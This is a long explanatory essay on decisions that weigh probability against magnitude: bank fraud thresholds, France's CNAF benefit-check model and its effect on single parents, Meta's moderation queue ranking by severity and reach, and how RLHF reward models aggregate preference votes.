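A tax office has to estimate how much someone might owe, but a bank knows the size of a payment before deciding whether to approve it. If the payment is fraudulent, the bank or its customer could lose roughly that amount. The bank can therefore train its model on past payments to predict the probability of fraud, and use the amount only when deciding which payments to stop.

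### From a fraud score to a blocked payment

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, use the same rule as the one for the charity's letters. Investigating a payment and contacting the cardholder costs the bank a fixed sum c, whether or not the payment is genuine, while letting a fraudulent payment through costs its full amount, A. If p is the probability of fraud, the bank should stop the payment when

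p > c / A.

The paper's example is a €1,000 payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud. If stopping a payment costs €10, the bank should stop a €1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above 1 percent, so it should stop this one. For a €50 payment the threshold is 20 percent, and a payment of less than €10 is never worth stopping.

A bank that wants to catch as many frauds as possible would ignore the amounts and stop the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Suppose its staff can check 1,000 payments a day and have 2,000 suspicious ones to choose from. Half are for €40 and have a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent, and half are for €4,000 and have a 2 percent chance.

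| | Catching the most frauds | Saving the most money |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 1,000 of €40 | 1,000 of €4,000 |
| Frauds caught | 200 | 20 |
| Genuine payments stopped | 800 | 980 |
| Losses prevented | €8,000 | €80,000 |

The money-saving bank prevents ten times the losses while catching a tenth as many frauds. Even with spare staff, it would not check the €40 payments, because checking them all would cost €10,000 and save €8,000.

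The two policies also inconvenience different honest customers. The money-saving bank needs very little evidence to block a large payment, such as a deposit on a flat. The other bank blocks small purchases that look odd, perhaps because the customer shops at night on foreign websites. Most people rarely make a large payment, but someone with unusual shopping habits could have a card blocked repeatedly.

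### What the experiments measured

Researchers call this approach example-dependent cost-sensitive learning, because each case carries its own cost. Höppner and colleagues went further than adjusting the threshold and built the costs into training as well. Their models minimise the average expected cost of their decisions. For payments that look alike, this cost is

p × A + s × (c − p × A),

where s is the model's score, between 0 and 1. The expression is lowest when s is 1 if the expected loss p × A exceeds c, and when s is 0 otherwise. Training therefore pushes the score towards a verdict on whether the payment is worth stopping, and the score stops being an estimate of the probability of fraud. The researchers then compared it with c / A all the same, although they derived that threshold for true probabilities. A large payment could therefore benefit twice from its size, through a higher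 score and through a lower threshold, and attract more false alarms.

The researchers tested two cost-trained models, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees, against ordinary versions of each on two data sets. The public one held 284,807 European card payments from two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The other came from a large bank and held 31,763 transactions from 2018 and 2019, of which 506 were fraudulent. They trained each model on half of a data set and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves, and did this five times.

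| Data | Saving from cost-trained logistic regression | Saving from cost-trained boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | €2,005.83 per test | €169.44 per test |
| Bank transactions | €0.62 per transaction | €3.25 per transaction |

On the card data, the cost-trained models also had better precision (the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds stopped). On the bank data, the cost-trained logistic regression saved the most money of the four models but had the worst F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts every fraud equally, regardless of the amount.

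These savings understate how much difference the amounts can make, because the ordinary models also used the c / A threshold. The experiment therefore measures only what cost-sensitive training adds for a bank that already considers amounts when making decisions. According to the paper, saving €0.62 per transaction could add up quickly at a bank handling over 100,000 transactions a day. But 1.6 percent of the transactions in the bank's data were fraudulent, about nine times the share in the card data, so a bank with less fraud would probably save less per transaction.

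A money-saving rule would miss many small frauds. In the card data, about a third of the fraudulent payments were for less than €1.10, and if a call costs €10, the rule would let them all through. That may be a mistake even on financial grounds, because criminals sometimes use a tiny payment to test a stolen card before making a large one. In the bank data, about a third of frauds were for more than €5,000, for which the threshold for calling would be a fraud probability below 0.2 percent.

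Höppner and colleagues report the money saved but not whose genuine payments the models stopped. Other researchers can't work this out from the public card data either. Apart from the time and amount of each payment, its features are anonymous mathematical combinations of the originals, so nobody can tell the age or wealth of the people wrongly stopped. Researchers could still count false alarms by size of payment, which would at least test the prediction that they fall on people who make large payments.

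### Pricing a wrongful block

The cost table in these experiments assigns the same cost to stopping a thief and stopping an honest customer, because the bank makes the same phone call in both cases. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) uses the same table for 236,735 card transactions. A missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction, and every alert costs whatever the bank spends investigating it. The table leaves out the harm to an honest customer whose payment is stopped, such as a missed train or embarrassment at the till. Höppner and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could add a cost for this friction.

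*FraudFox* (2026), which describes a system for screening orders, does so. It calls multiplying the price by the fraud score the "straightforward (but wrong) answer". Its calculation includes the cost of an investigation and a separate cost, f, which the company bears only when it investigates an honest customer. Leaving out the profit on genuine orders, the threshold becomes

p > (c + f) / (A + f).

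| Payment | Threshold with no friction cost | Threshold when f is €50 |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 50% | 86% |
| €100 | 10% | 40% |
| €1,000 | 1% | 5.7% |
| €5,000 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

With c still at €10, adding €50 for friction protects customers whatever the size of the payment. But the standard of evidence for stopping a €5,000 payment remains very low, because a fixed €50 is small compared with the possible loss. The standard would rise much further if the bank assumed that blocking a large payment does more harm than blocking a small one, as it probably does when the payment is the deposit on someone's home.

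*FraudFox* measures f as the business the company loses when an annoyed customer buys less, or as the price of a coupon to make amends. Both are costs to the company. If the company estimated these costs separately for each customer, people who spend little would get less protection, because offending them would cost the company less.

Other recent papers give every fraud the same cost, whatever its size, but differ on which mistake is worse. *SecureBank* (2025) assumes that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. With the threshold chosen on that basis, its model caught 85 of the 98 frauds in the validation data and raised 34 false alarms. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) gives more weight to wrongly declined payments, on the grounds that the lost future business outweighs the loss from a single fraud.

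If correct decisions carry no penalty, *SecureBank*'s weights imply stopping any payment with more than about a 2 percent chance of fraud. Any weights that penalize a wrongful decline more than a missed fraud imply a threshold above 50 percent. A payment with a 10 percent chance of fraud would therefore be stopped under *SecureBank*'s weights and approved under the others. *SecureBank* describes its ratio as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of banks' real costs.

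For very small payments, no choice of weights makes individual checks worthwhile. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studies fraud detection for software agents that spend money. The typical payment in its data is $0.007, and it assumes that a human review costs $1. Running the detector on the test traffic then costs $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at 10 cents a review, the detector costs more than the payments are worth. The paper concludes that reviewers should examine an agent only once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than examine single payments. That shifts the risk of a wrongful check towards agents that make thousands of small payments, because they can accumulate enough suspicious ones to justify a review. An agent that makes only a few will probably never be reviewed.

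### What the French benefits model predicts

Benefit agencies, like tax offices, do not know in advance how much money a check will recover. France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), leads a network of local offices that pay family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Since 2010, it has used statistical models to choose which households to check. It began using a new version in January 2026 and published the code.

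CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the model's target as whether a household has received an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. The model estimates the probability that both cutoffs are met, so a household overpaid by €600 over six months gets the same label as one overpaid by €20,000 over two years. A household overpaid by €2,000 in three months is labelled as if it had received the correct amount. CNAF included the minimum duration to avoid checking households whose overpayments would have resolved themselves.

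Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, the account of an investigation with the newspaper Le Monde, describes the target differently. Citing a training manual, it refers to monthly overpayments of €600 for at least six months, which would total at least €3,600. CNAF's document explicitly states that €600 is the total over six months, an average of €100 a month, and that the previous model, designed in 2018, had the same target.

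An honest mistake on an income form counts the same as a lie in the label for CNAF's model, though journalists and campaigners often call it a fraud model. In 2024, 7 percent of the checks that came from the model ended in a finding of fraud. The label also excludes underpayments, even though a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks correct is owed to households. CNAF justifies the exclusion by estimating that 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments.

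CNAF trained the new model on 12,000 households that it had checked at random, which largely avoids the selective labels problem. In that sample, 18 percent of households met the definition, compared with only about 11 percent in the sample behind the previous model, judging by figures in CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*. Benefit rules changed in between, but CNAF also notes that benefits have risen with inflation while the cutoff has stayed at €600. A fixed cutoff can therefore include more households over time without anyone deciding that it should.

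The size of a household's benefits affects its score even though the model doesn't predict amounts. In the part of the new model that covers the period before income forms came pre-filled, receiving between €200 and €1,400 a month multiplies the odds of meeting the definition by 1.5 compared with receiving less, and receiving more than €1,400 multiplies them by 1.9. CNAF explains that larger benefits in themselves make a household more likely to pass €600 when something goes wrong. The cutoff gives priority to households that could owe €600, but no extra priority to those that could owe far more.

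### Who scores highest

According to the minutes of a CNAF working group, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), 31 percent of single-parent households have a long and large overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households. Single-parent households account for 27 percent of these overpayments, which implies that they are about 16 percent of all households. But under the 2018 model, they account for 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores and 49 percent of the top 1 percent.

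Ranking by probability can concentrate checks on one group, as it did in the simulated tax audits. The working group expected single parents to make up about half of those checked if CNAF checked 1 percent of households, and 40 to 43 percent if it checked 5 percent.

At 1 percent, a single-parent household would be about five times as likely to be checked as any other household. If the same share of checks were mistaken in both groups, meaning that the household didn't meet the model's definition, a single parent who didn't meet the definition would be between six and seven times as likely to be checked as anyone else who didn't. The real ratio could be higher or lower. CNAF has not published the share of mistaken checks for each group, and Lighthouse Reports could not obtain those figures.

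Lighthouse Reports found that 35 percent of the households flagged since 2019 had to repay something, compared with about 15 percent in random checks from 2016 and 2017. In another 17 percent of cases, CNAF owed the household money. So in at least 48 percent of the checks, neither side owed anything. By the model's definition, at least 65 percent were false positives, since those households had nothing to repay. The checks recovered an average of €821 each, or roughly €2,350 for each household that had to repay.

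The model accounted for 46 percent of the 91,000 checks that inspectors made in person in 2024. According to CNAF, it accounts for less than 1 percent of all checks, but most of the others are automatic comparisons with other agencies' records, which a household may never notice. Lighthouse Reports describes inspectors arriving unannounced, counting toothbrushes to work out how many people live in a home, questioning neighbours and going through bank records. For a household that has done nothing wrong, such a visit is a far heavier burden than a data comparison.

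### How the agency answered its critics

In 2023, CNAF told Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde that the model was meant to classify files by complexity, and that it used its variables "without discriminatory intent". Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that the fund had never audited any of its models for bias. CNAF has since set up an ethics committee, and its new model leaves out gender, nationality, address and records of how people contact the agency.

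It also dropped family type as an input. The 2018 model had multiplied a single parent's odds by 1.7 relative to a couple with children. In the part of the new model that covers the period before pre-filled forms, single parents make up 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores, the same share as previously. In the part that covers the period since then, they make up 40 percent. Removing the variable made little difference to their share, probably because single parents differ from other households in the benefits they receive and the income they have to declare, which the model still uses.

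Fifteen organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to withdraw the model. *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a filing led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, argues that the new version discriminates directly and indirectly. It cites a CNAF study showing that single mothers, unemployed people, households on low wages and couples that include a foreign national are over-represented among those with the top 5 percent of scores. CNAF responded that the study was not reliable enough to prove discrimination, and that the model's variables are essential for calculating benefits. La Quadrature du Net replies that needing a fact to calculate benefits doesn't justify using it to decide whom to investigate.

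The two sides also disagree about whether inspectors or the model decides whom to check. CNAF says that inspectors do, and according to the working group's minutes, 37 percent of the households with scores of 0.9 or more went a year without a check. But according to the same minutes, inspectors check almost all of the top 1 percent, because they see the files in order of score.

CNAF concedes that its method falls more on people with low incomes than on the better off. It argues that this is unavoidable when most of the money at risk is in means-tested benefits. It also argues that the obvious alternatives, selecting households at random or taking those with the largest benefits, would lead to more checks on people with no income. These people currently score lower because they have less to report incorrectly. In the random sample, 15 percent of them met the definition, compared with 26 percent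 of those earning up to 40 percent of the minimum wage.

However, choosing the households with the largest benefits differs from predicting which households have the largest overpayments. CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) records that the agency showed its ethics committee who would be in the top 5 percent by benefits received. CNAF has published no such comparison for a model that predicts the amount overpaid, although its random checks provide the data to train such a model.

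CNAF has also not fully tested other cutoffs. The working group asked what a €1,000 cutoff would do, but according to the minutes, measuring this would require building a whole new model, which would be a disproportionate amount of work. CNAF had looked at descriptive statistics and found no better cutoff, but such statistics are unlikely to reveal the kind of shift between income groups that higher cutoffs caused in the simulated IRS audits. CNAF could get a rough answer with much less work by changing only the label and keeping the existing variables.

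Predicting dollars spared poor households in the simulated audits, but predicting euros overpaid might not. A household can't be overpaid more than it receives, and means-tested benefits are largest for families with low declared incomes, so a magnitude target could move checks further towards them. But the largest overpayments may go to people who earn much more than they declare, and households with no income make fewer errors.

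CNAF plans to monitor the average and median overpayment its checks uncover, and compare them with the results of selecting cases at random or by largest benefit. It will also track whether the checks over-represent groups such as single parents or foreign nationals. The plan does not include the share of checks within each group that find nothing, which would show who bears the model's mistakes.

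## Content moderation by likelihood, severity and reach

A benefit agency can measure an overpayment in euros, but there is no agreed unit for the harm a social media post does. Platforms approximate that harm with the severity of the violation and the post's reach, or how many people will see it. A platform that ranks posts only by the chance that they break a rule ignores both. Multiplying that chance by severity, by predicted views or by both can change which posts and speakers moderators review.

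### From a risk score to a removal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs many models that each score posts for one kind of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company may automatically remove posts that its systems rate as near-certain to break a rule, and it queues less certain cases for human reviewers. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that in late 2021 about 15,000 reviewers examined more than 2 million pieces of content a day.

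Automatic removal has no fixed limit on the number of posts, so a decision threshold determines which ones are removed. Human reviewers have limited time, so the order in which they review posts matters. Meta orders its review queue by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, which the company says left too little time for the most harmful ones.

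Even the choice of classifier depends on how a platform weighs mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which compares language models as moderators, gives each one a cost of

(1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss.

Here π is the share of posts that are harmful, FA and Miss are the rates of false alarms and misses, and λ is how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. One model had the lowest weighted error when at most 5 percent of posts were harmful, and another did when harmful posts were common and misses were much worse than false alarms. The formula gives every miss the same weight, whether ten people or a million would have seen the post.

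### One queue, four rankings

Suppose a platform can act on 100 of 220 posts, each by a different person. A false positive is a post it removes that breaks no rule.

| | Chance of breaking a rule | Severity | Future views per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crude insults | 95% | 1 | 200 |
| 100 threats in small groups | 80% | 20 | 50 |
| 20 borderline posts from popular accounts | 30% | 1 | 50,000 |

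A ranking by likelihood puts the borderline posts last, even though each one has 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000 expected harmful views, as many as 79 of the insults combined. If the platform removes every post it selects, with no human check, the four possible rankings produce these averages.

| Ranking | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Harmful views remaining | Real threats left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
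| Likelihood | 100 insults | 5 | 304,000 | 80 |
| Likelihood × severity | 100 threats | 20 | 319,000 | 0 |
| Likelihood × views | 20 borderline, 80 insults | 18 | 7,800 | 80 |
| Likelihood × severity × views | 20 borderline, 80 threats | 30 | 19,800 | 16 |

Adding views to the likelihood ranking cuts harmful exposure by 97 percent but leaves every real threat up. Adding severity instead removes the threats but leaves almost all the exposure. The choice of ranking also changes who wrongly loses posts. Under the likelihood ranking, it is five people whose posts merely looked like insults, while under both rankings that use views, it is 14 popular accounts.

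Those 14 posts would have had 700,000 legitimate views, more than twice the 300,000 harmful views that the platform prevents by removing the other six. Reach therefore increases the harm of a wrongful removal as well as the benefit of a correct one. When both grow in proportion to the audience, the number of views does not affect the decision under Elkan's rule for acting without a budget. If blocking one legitimate view does as much harm as allowing one view of a mild violation, the platform should remove a suspected mild violation only when it is more likely than not to break a rule, however many people would see it. For a suspected threat with a severity of 20, a 5 percent chance would be enough. Reach can justify removal on weaker evidence only if the harm of a wrongful removal grows more slowly than the audience, as it might if most of that harm falls on the speaker.

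Reach is a better reason to send a post to a reviewer first. If reviewers judged every post correctly, the 14 legitimate posts would stay up and reviewers would lose the time spent on 14 reviews. If they misjudged one post in ten, the last ranking would produce about 3 wrongful removals instead of 30. The true figure would probably be higher, because borderline posts are the hardest for people to judge.

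### The formula Meta described

Avadhanula and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, give the value of reviewing a violating post as

(predicted future views + constant) × severity.

Severity is zero when a reviewer finds no violation, so a prediction of severity already accounts for the chance of a violation. Severity is a magnitude target, and the formula multiplies its predicted value by reach.

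The constant raises the ranking of severe posts that few people will see. In the example, the borderline posts rank first when the constant is zero, and the threats move ahead of them once it exceeds about 905. With a constant of 1,000, the platform would select all 100 threats, as it would if it ignored views. The paper does not disclose the constant Meta uses, although its value can determine whether a reviewer ever sees abuse in a small group.

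Predicting views is a separate problem. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, treat each view as an event that can lead to more views, for instance when someone shares the post. If a post is getting λ views an hour and α measures how quickly interest fades, its expected views over the next t hours are

(λ / α) × (1 − e^(−αt)).

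A post with 1,000 views an hour and an α of 0.1 is expected to get another 10,000 views, about 6,300 of them in the next ten hours. A reviewer who reaches it after ten hours can prevent only the remaining 3,700. The researchers chose to predict a number of views because a yes-or-no label such as "viral" does little to help rank posts that are all likely to be popular.

Meta's system uses this kind of forecast and prioritises posts whose value is changing fastest. Because only future views count, a threat that everyone in a small group has already read is ranked almost entirely on its severity and the constant.

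A score of 0.8 from one risk model may mean something different from 0.8 from another, so the system also rescales each model's scores using the severity that reviewers find, then takes the highest. Meta learns a post's true severity only if someone reviews it, which is the selective labels problem again. To reduce this problem, the system adds a bonus to more uncertain scores, so reviewers see some posts partly because their labels will help train the models.

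Meta tested the method for 12 days in August 2021, on about 2.1 million reviews. With the same number of reviewers, it produced 13 percent more value than the previous system (95 percent confidence interval, 0.9 to 25.2 percent). The previous system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. But Meta measured value with the same formula it used to rank the posts, so the test could not show whether the formula gives the right weights to reach and severity.

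### Counting views instead of posts

Meta's main public measure of harmful content, prevalence, also depends on reach. It is the share of all content views that are of violating content. Meta estimates it by sampling views and checking them for violating content, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one.

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, said the company measured hate speech by views because a small amount of content can go viral very quickly, according to AdExchanger. In the third quarter of 2020, hate speech accounted for between 10 and 11 of every 10,000 views. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) adds that the measure includes harmful posts that nobody detected or reported, which a count of removals would miss.

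Prevalence within a category of violation doesn't account for severity, so a view of a mild insult counts as much as a view of the worst slur. A company judged on total prevalence would prefer to rank content by likelihood and views, which in the example leaves all 80 threats up. The average can also hide who is exposed. If 0.1 percent of views are of hate speech and all of them go to 1 percent of users, who view as much content as the average user, then a tenth of what those users see is hate speech.

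### The worst of the worst

Weighting by severity requires someone to decide which violations are worst. Facebook researchers spent two years on this in an internal effort called Project WoW, short for "worst of the worst", according to a 2021 Washington Post investigation.

In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform. Almost all of the ten posts rated worst attacked minority groups, and half attacked Black people. But according to an internal document from April 2020, about 90 percent of the hate speech that Facebook's software removed expressed contempt, inferiority or disgust towards White people and men, though the period this covered is unclear. The software was good at finding common, less harmful statements such as "men are pigs", but often missed rarer, more harmful ones. Facebook had also decided not to let the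 software delete many slurs automatically, because it could not easily tell when people were using them positively within their own community.

Most of these removals were probably correct under Facebook's rules, which banned contempt for any of these groups. Like audits that find a $300 debt, they caught likely violations with relatively little at stake.

Black users faced a different error. The software often removed their posts when they criticised White people while describing discrimination. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, report that some Black users wrote "wipipo" instead of "white" to avoid removal. A 2019 civil rights audit also found that Facebook was removing too many posts in which people spoke out about discrimination. Facebook did not track whether it removed some groups' posts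 more than others', so there are no false positive rates by group.

The researchers proposed that the software automatically remove only direct threats against anyone and attacks on Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. Users could still report other attacks for human review. In February 2020, executives rejected most of the plan. People familiar with the debate told the Post that the executives thought it protected too few groups, since the software would no longer have removed attacks on women or Mexicans automatically. Resistance from "conservative partners" was also a concern, according to an internal document. Two people familiar with the debate said the decision left minorities more likely to encounter racist language on the site. A spokesman said the full plan would have reduced automated removals of hate speech.

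Executives agreed to stop automatically deleting contemptuous comments about White people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. The change may have spared some people who were discussing racism. It could not by itself catch more of the worst posts, because automatic removal has no fixed number of deletions to reallocate from one kind of post to another.

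### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta extended this approach to many more kinds of violation in January 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta continued to search for illegal content and severe violations, but began to rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. Severity now works partly as a cutoff, so a mild violation that a million people will see may not be reviewed until a user reports it, even though software searches for severe violations that only ten people will see.

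Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within months, while prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a later rise in violent and graphic content to the company's changes to reduce mistakes. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between wrongful removals and exposure, though Meta says it has since taken steps to limit the rise.

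Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025, allowing some attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. A post that once counted as a missed violation could then count as permitted speech. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the reported stability probably doesn't reflect what is happening on the platforms, because Meta changed how it assesses violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, welcomes less reliance on automated flagging in theory but condemns the new rules.

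Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a global measure called enforcement precision, the share of removals that are correct. It was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content, a figure that counts the same mistakes but divides them by everything people posted instead of by removals. By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta published no global figure from before the 2025 change, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the change improved precision.

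Meta thus measures harmful exposure by the number of views but counts mistakes by the number of posts. Wrongly removing a post lowers precision by the same amount whether ten people or a million would have seen it. In the example, the ranking by likelihood and views has a precision of 82 percent, yet it suppresses more than twice as many views of legitimate posts as of harmful ones.

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta credits to large language models. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16 percent to 0.20–0.21 percent, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Some earlier shifts came from changes in how prevalence was measured. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appeared to increase because better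 reviewer training had changed how people labelled the samples.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside group, found a fourfold rise in hateful comments on Facebook since 2025, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). This rise may not show up in prevalence if each comment gets few views. Meta denies that its 2025 policy changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

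### Small communities and popular speakers

Weighting by reach can let reviewers prevent far more exposure in the same number of hours. This argument is strongest for harms that add up over an audience, such as a false health claim, because each extra viewer might act on it. But a threat or a bullying campaign can do most of its damage when its target reads it. If it has 50 views, multiplying its severity by views attributes most of the harm to the 49 people who weren't the target.

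User reports may not fill the gap. Members of a group that shares abusive posts have little reason to report them, and the person attacked may not be able to see the posts. A report doesn't guarantee human review either. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that Facebook was still not fully reviewing everything users flagged, three years after the pandemic led it to rely more on automation.

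Popular speakers face the opposite problem. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, a paper by Facebook researchers about simulating review queues, consider a formula for monitoring posts that spread quickly:

predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃).

The three probabilities are the chances that a post is about civic matters, health or COVID-19, and the weights set each topic's priority. The formula does not include the chance that the post breaks a rule. With a weight of 4, a doctor's post that is 90 percent likely to be about health and will get 100,000 views ranks as if it would get 360,000. In simulations, a weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with a modest loss of overall coverage.

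A review does little harm if the post stays up, but mistakes about prominent speakers can be serious. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that in autumn 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the US protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. These cases don't show that ranking by reach was the cause.

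Less popular speakers may get too little human attention when software wrongly removes their posts. According to VentureBeat, a Facebook product manager said in 2020 that the company expected to use more automation for less severe violations, especially in posts that weren't spreading quickly. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) notes that the number of views a borderline post had can affect whether a person checks it after its automatic removal. If more views make a check more likely, someone with a small following has less chance of getting a wrongly removed post back without appealing.

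Meta is replacing many reviewers with newer AI systems. In a statement in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Employees said the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both could be true, since average results across all posts can improve while results for a small language community get worse.

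Platforms can prioritize posts by reach and still make sure that little-seen ones get reviewed. Makhijani and colleagues warn that ranking queues strictly by importance can leave a lower-priority queue with no reviewers if all of them are able to work on a higher-priority one. They describe reserving a percentage of reviewers' time for each queue, and using a formula that raises a post's priority the longer it waits. Either method could ensure that someone eventually reviews a threat posted in a small group, but some widely seen posts would then stay up longer.

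## Reward models: how often people prefer an answer and how much

Facebook's researchers asked users to rate posts to find out which were worst. Companies that train chatbots usually just ask people to pick the better of two answers. They use these votes to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each vote is a yes-or-no label that records which answer someone prefers, but not how much they gain from it.

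### From votes to scores

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that the scores determine how people vote, through the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have the same score, each should win half the votes. An answer 1 point ahead should win 73 percent, and one 3 points ahead should win 95 percent.

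Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. The loss for each vote is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer is 3 points ahead, and 3.05 when it is 3 points behind. Training on each vote raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the changes are largest when the model has the two in the wrong order.

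Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that almost everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula gives both improvements the same gap between scores. They add that real data sets typically contain only one vote on each pair. The model therefore has to combine votes from different people, and the gap depends on how many of them agree. If one person voted on the same pair many times, the gap might measure how strongly they felt, since someone who barely prefers A would sometimes pick B.

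### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

Suppose 100 users each vote once between answers A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit of benefit, forty prefer B by 3 units, and everyone votes for the answer they prefer. If g is the gap r_A − r_B, the total loss is

−60 log σ(g) − 40 log σ(−g).

This is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and the reward model scores A higher than B. The calculation doesn't use the sizes of the preferences, so the gap would still be 0.41 if the forty preferred B by 300 units each.

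B has the larger total benefit, 120 units to A's 60. The calculation is p × m, as for tax debts, where p is the share of people who prefer an answer and m is the average amount they gain from it. Per person, that gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units for A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B.

If the chatbot must give everyone the same answer, each person who gets the answer they like less counts as an error. Choosing A causes 40 errors and a total loss of 120 units, while choosing B causes 60 errors and a total loss of 60 units. Training on votes favours A, which minimises the number of errors but places them all on the people who lose the most.

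*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on users' votes, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users get slightly more relevant answers, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

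The result depends on people voting consistently. Suppose instead that each person's votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own benefits as the scores. The sixty vote for A only 73 percent of the time, while the forty vote for B 95 percent of the time. A wins 46 percent of all votes, so the reward model correctly favours B. If everyone votes more consistently, as if their benefits were three times as large, A wins 57 percent and the model favours A again. Inconsistent votes from people with little at stake can therefore lead the model to favour the answer with the larger total benefit.

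### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's votes but is missing from the model's data, such as who is voting. They prove that with hidden context and plenty of votes on every pair of answers, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average share of the votes against the alternatives.

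Under this rule, adding a third answer can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose the developers also collect votes on an answer C, which the sixty like least and the forty rank between B and A. A wins 60 percent of the votes against B and 60 percent against C. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model now ranks B first, even though most people prefer A to B and nobody's benefits have changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that RLHF inherits this known flaw of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here the flaw helps the forty, but a different third answer could have hurt them.

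Siththaranjan and colleagues show that votes rank answers in the same order as average benefit when people's opinions vary in the same way for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers matter far more to some people than to others. In one simulation, options had average values between 0 and 1, and those above 0.8 were worth either double their average or nothing, with equal chances. The best option was worth 1 on average, but the Borda formula ranks it level with an option worth 0.45, because it loses nearly every vote when it is worth nothing.

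The researchers prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from votes alone, even with unlimited votes. If people could report their benefits as numbers, an ordinary model trained with squared error would learn the average benefit.

### How much benefit voting can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a chatbot could provide to the average benefit it provides after training on votes. They assume that each person's benefit from an answer ranges from 0 to 1 and that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in benefit multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more consistently people vote for what they prefer.

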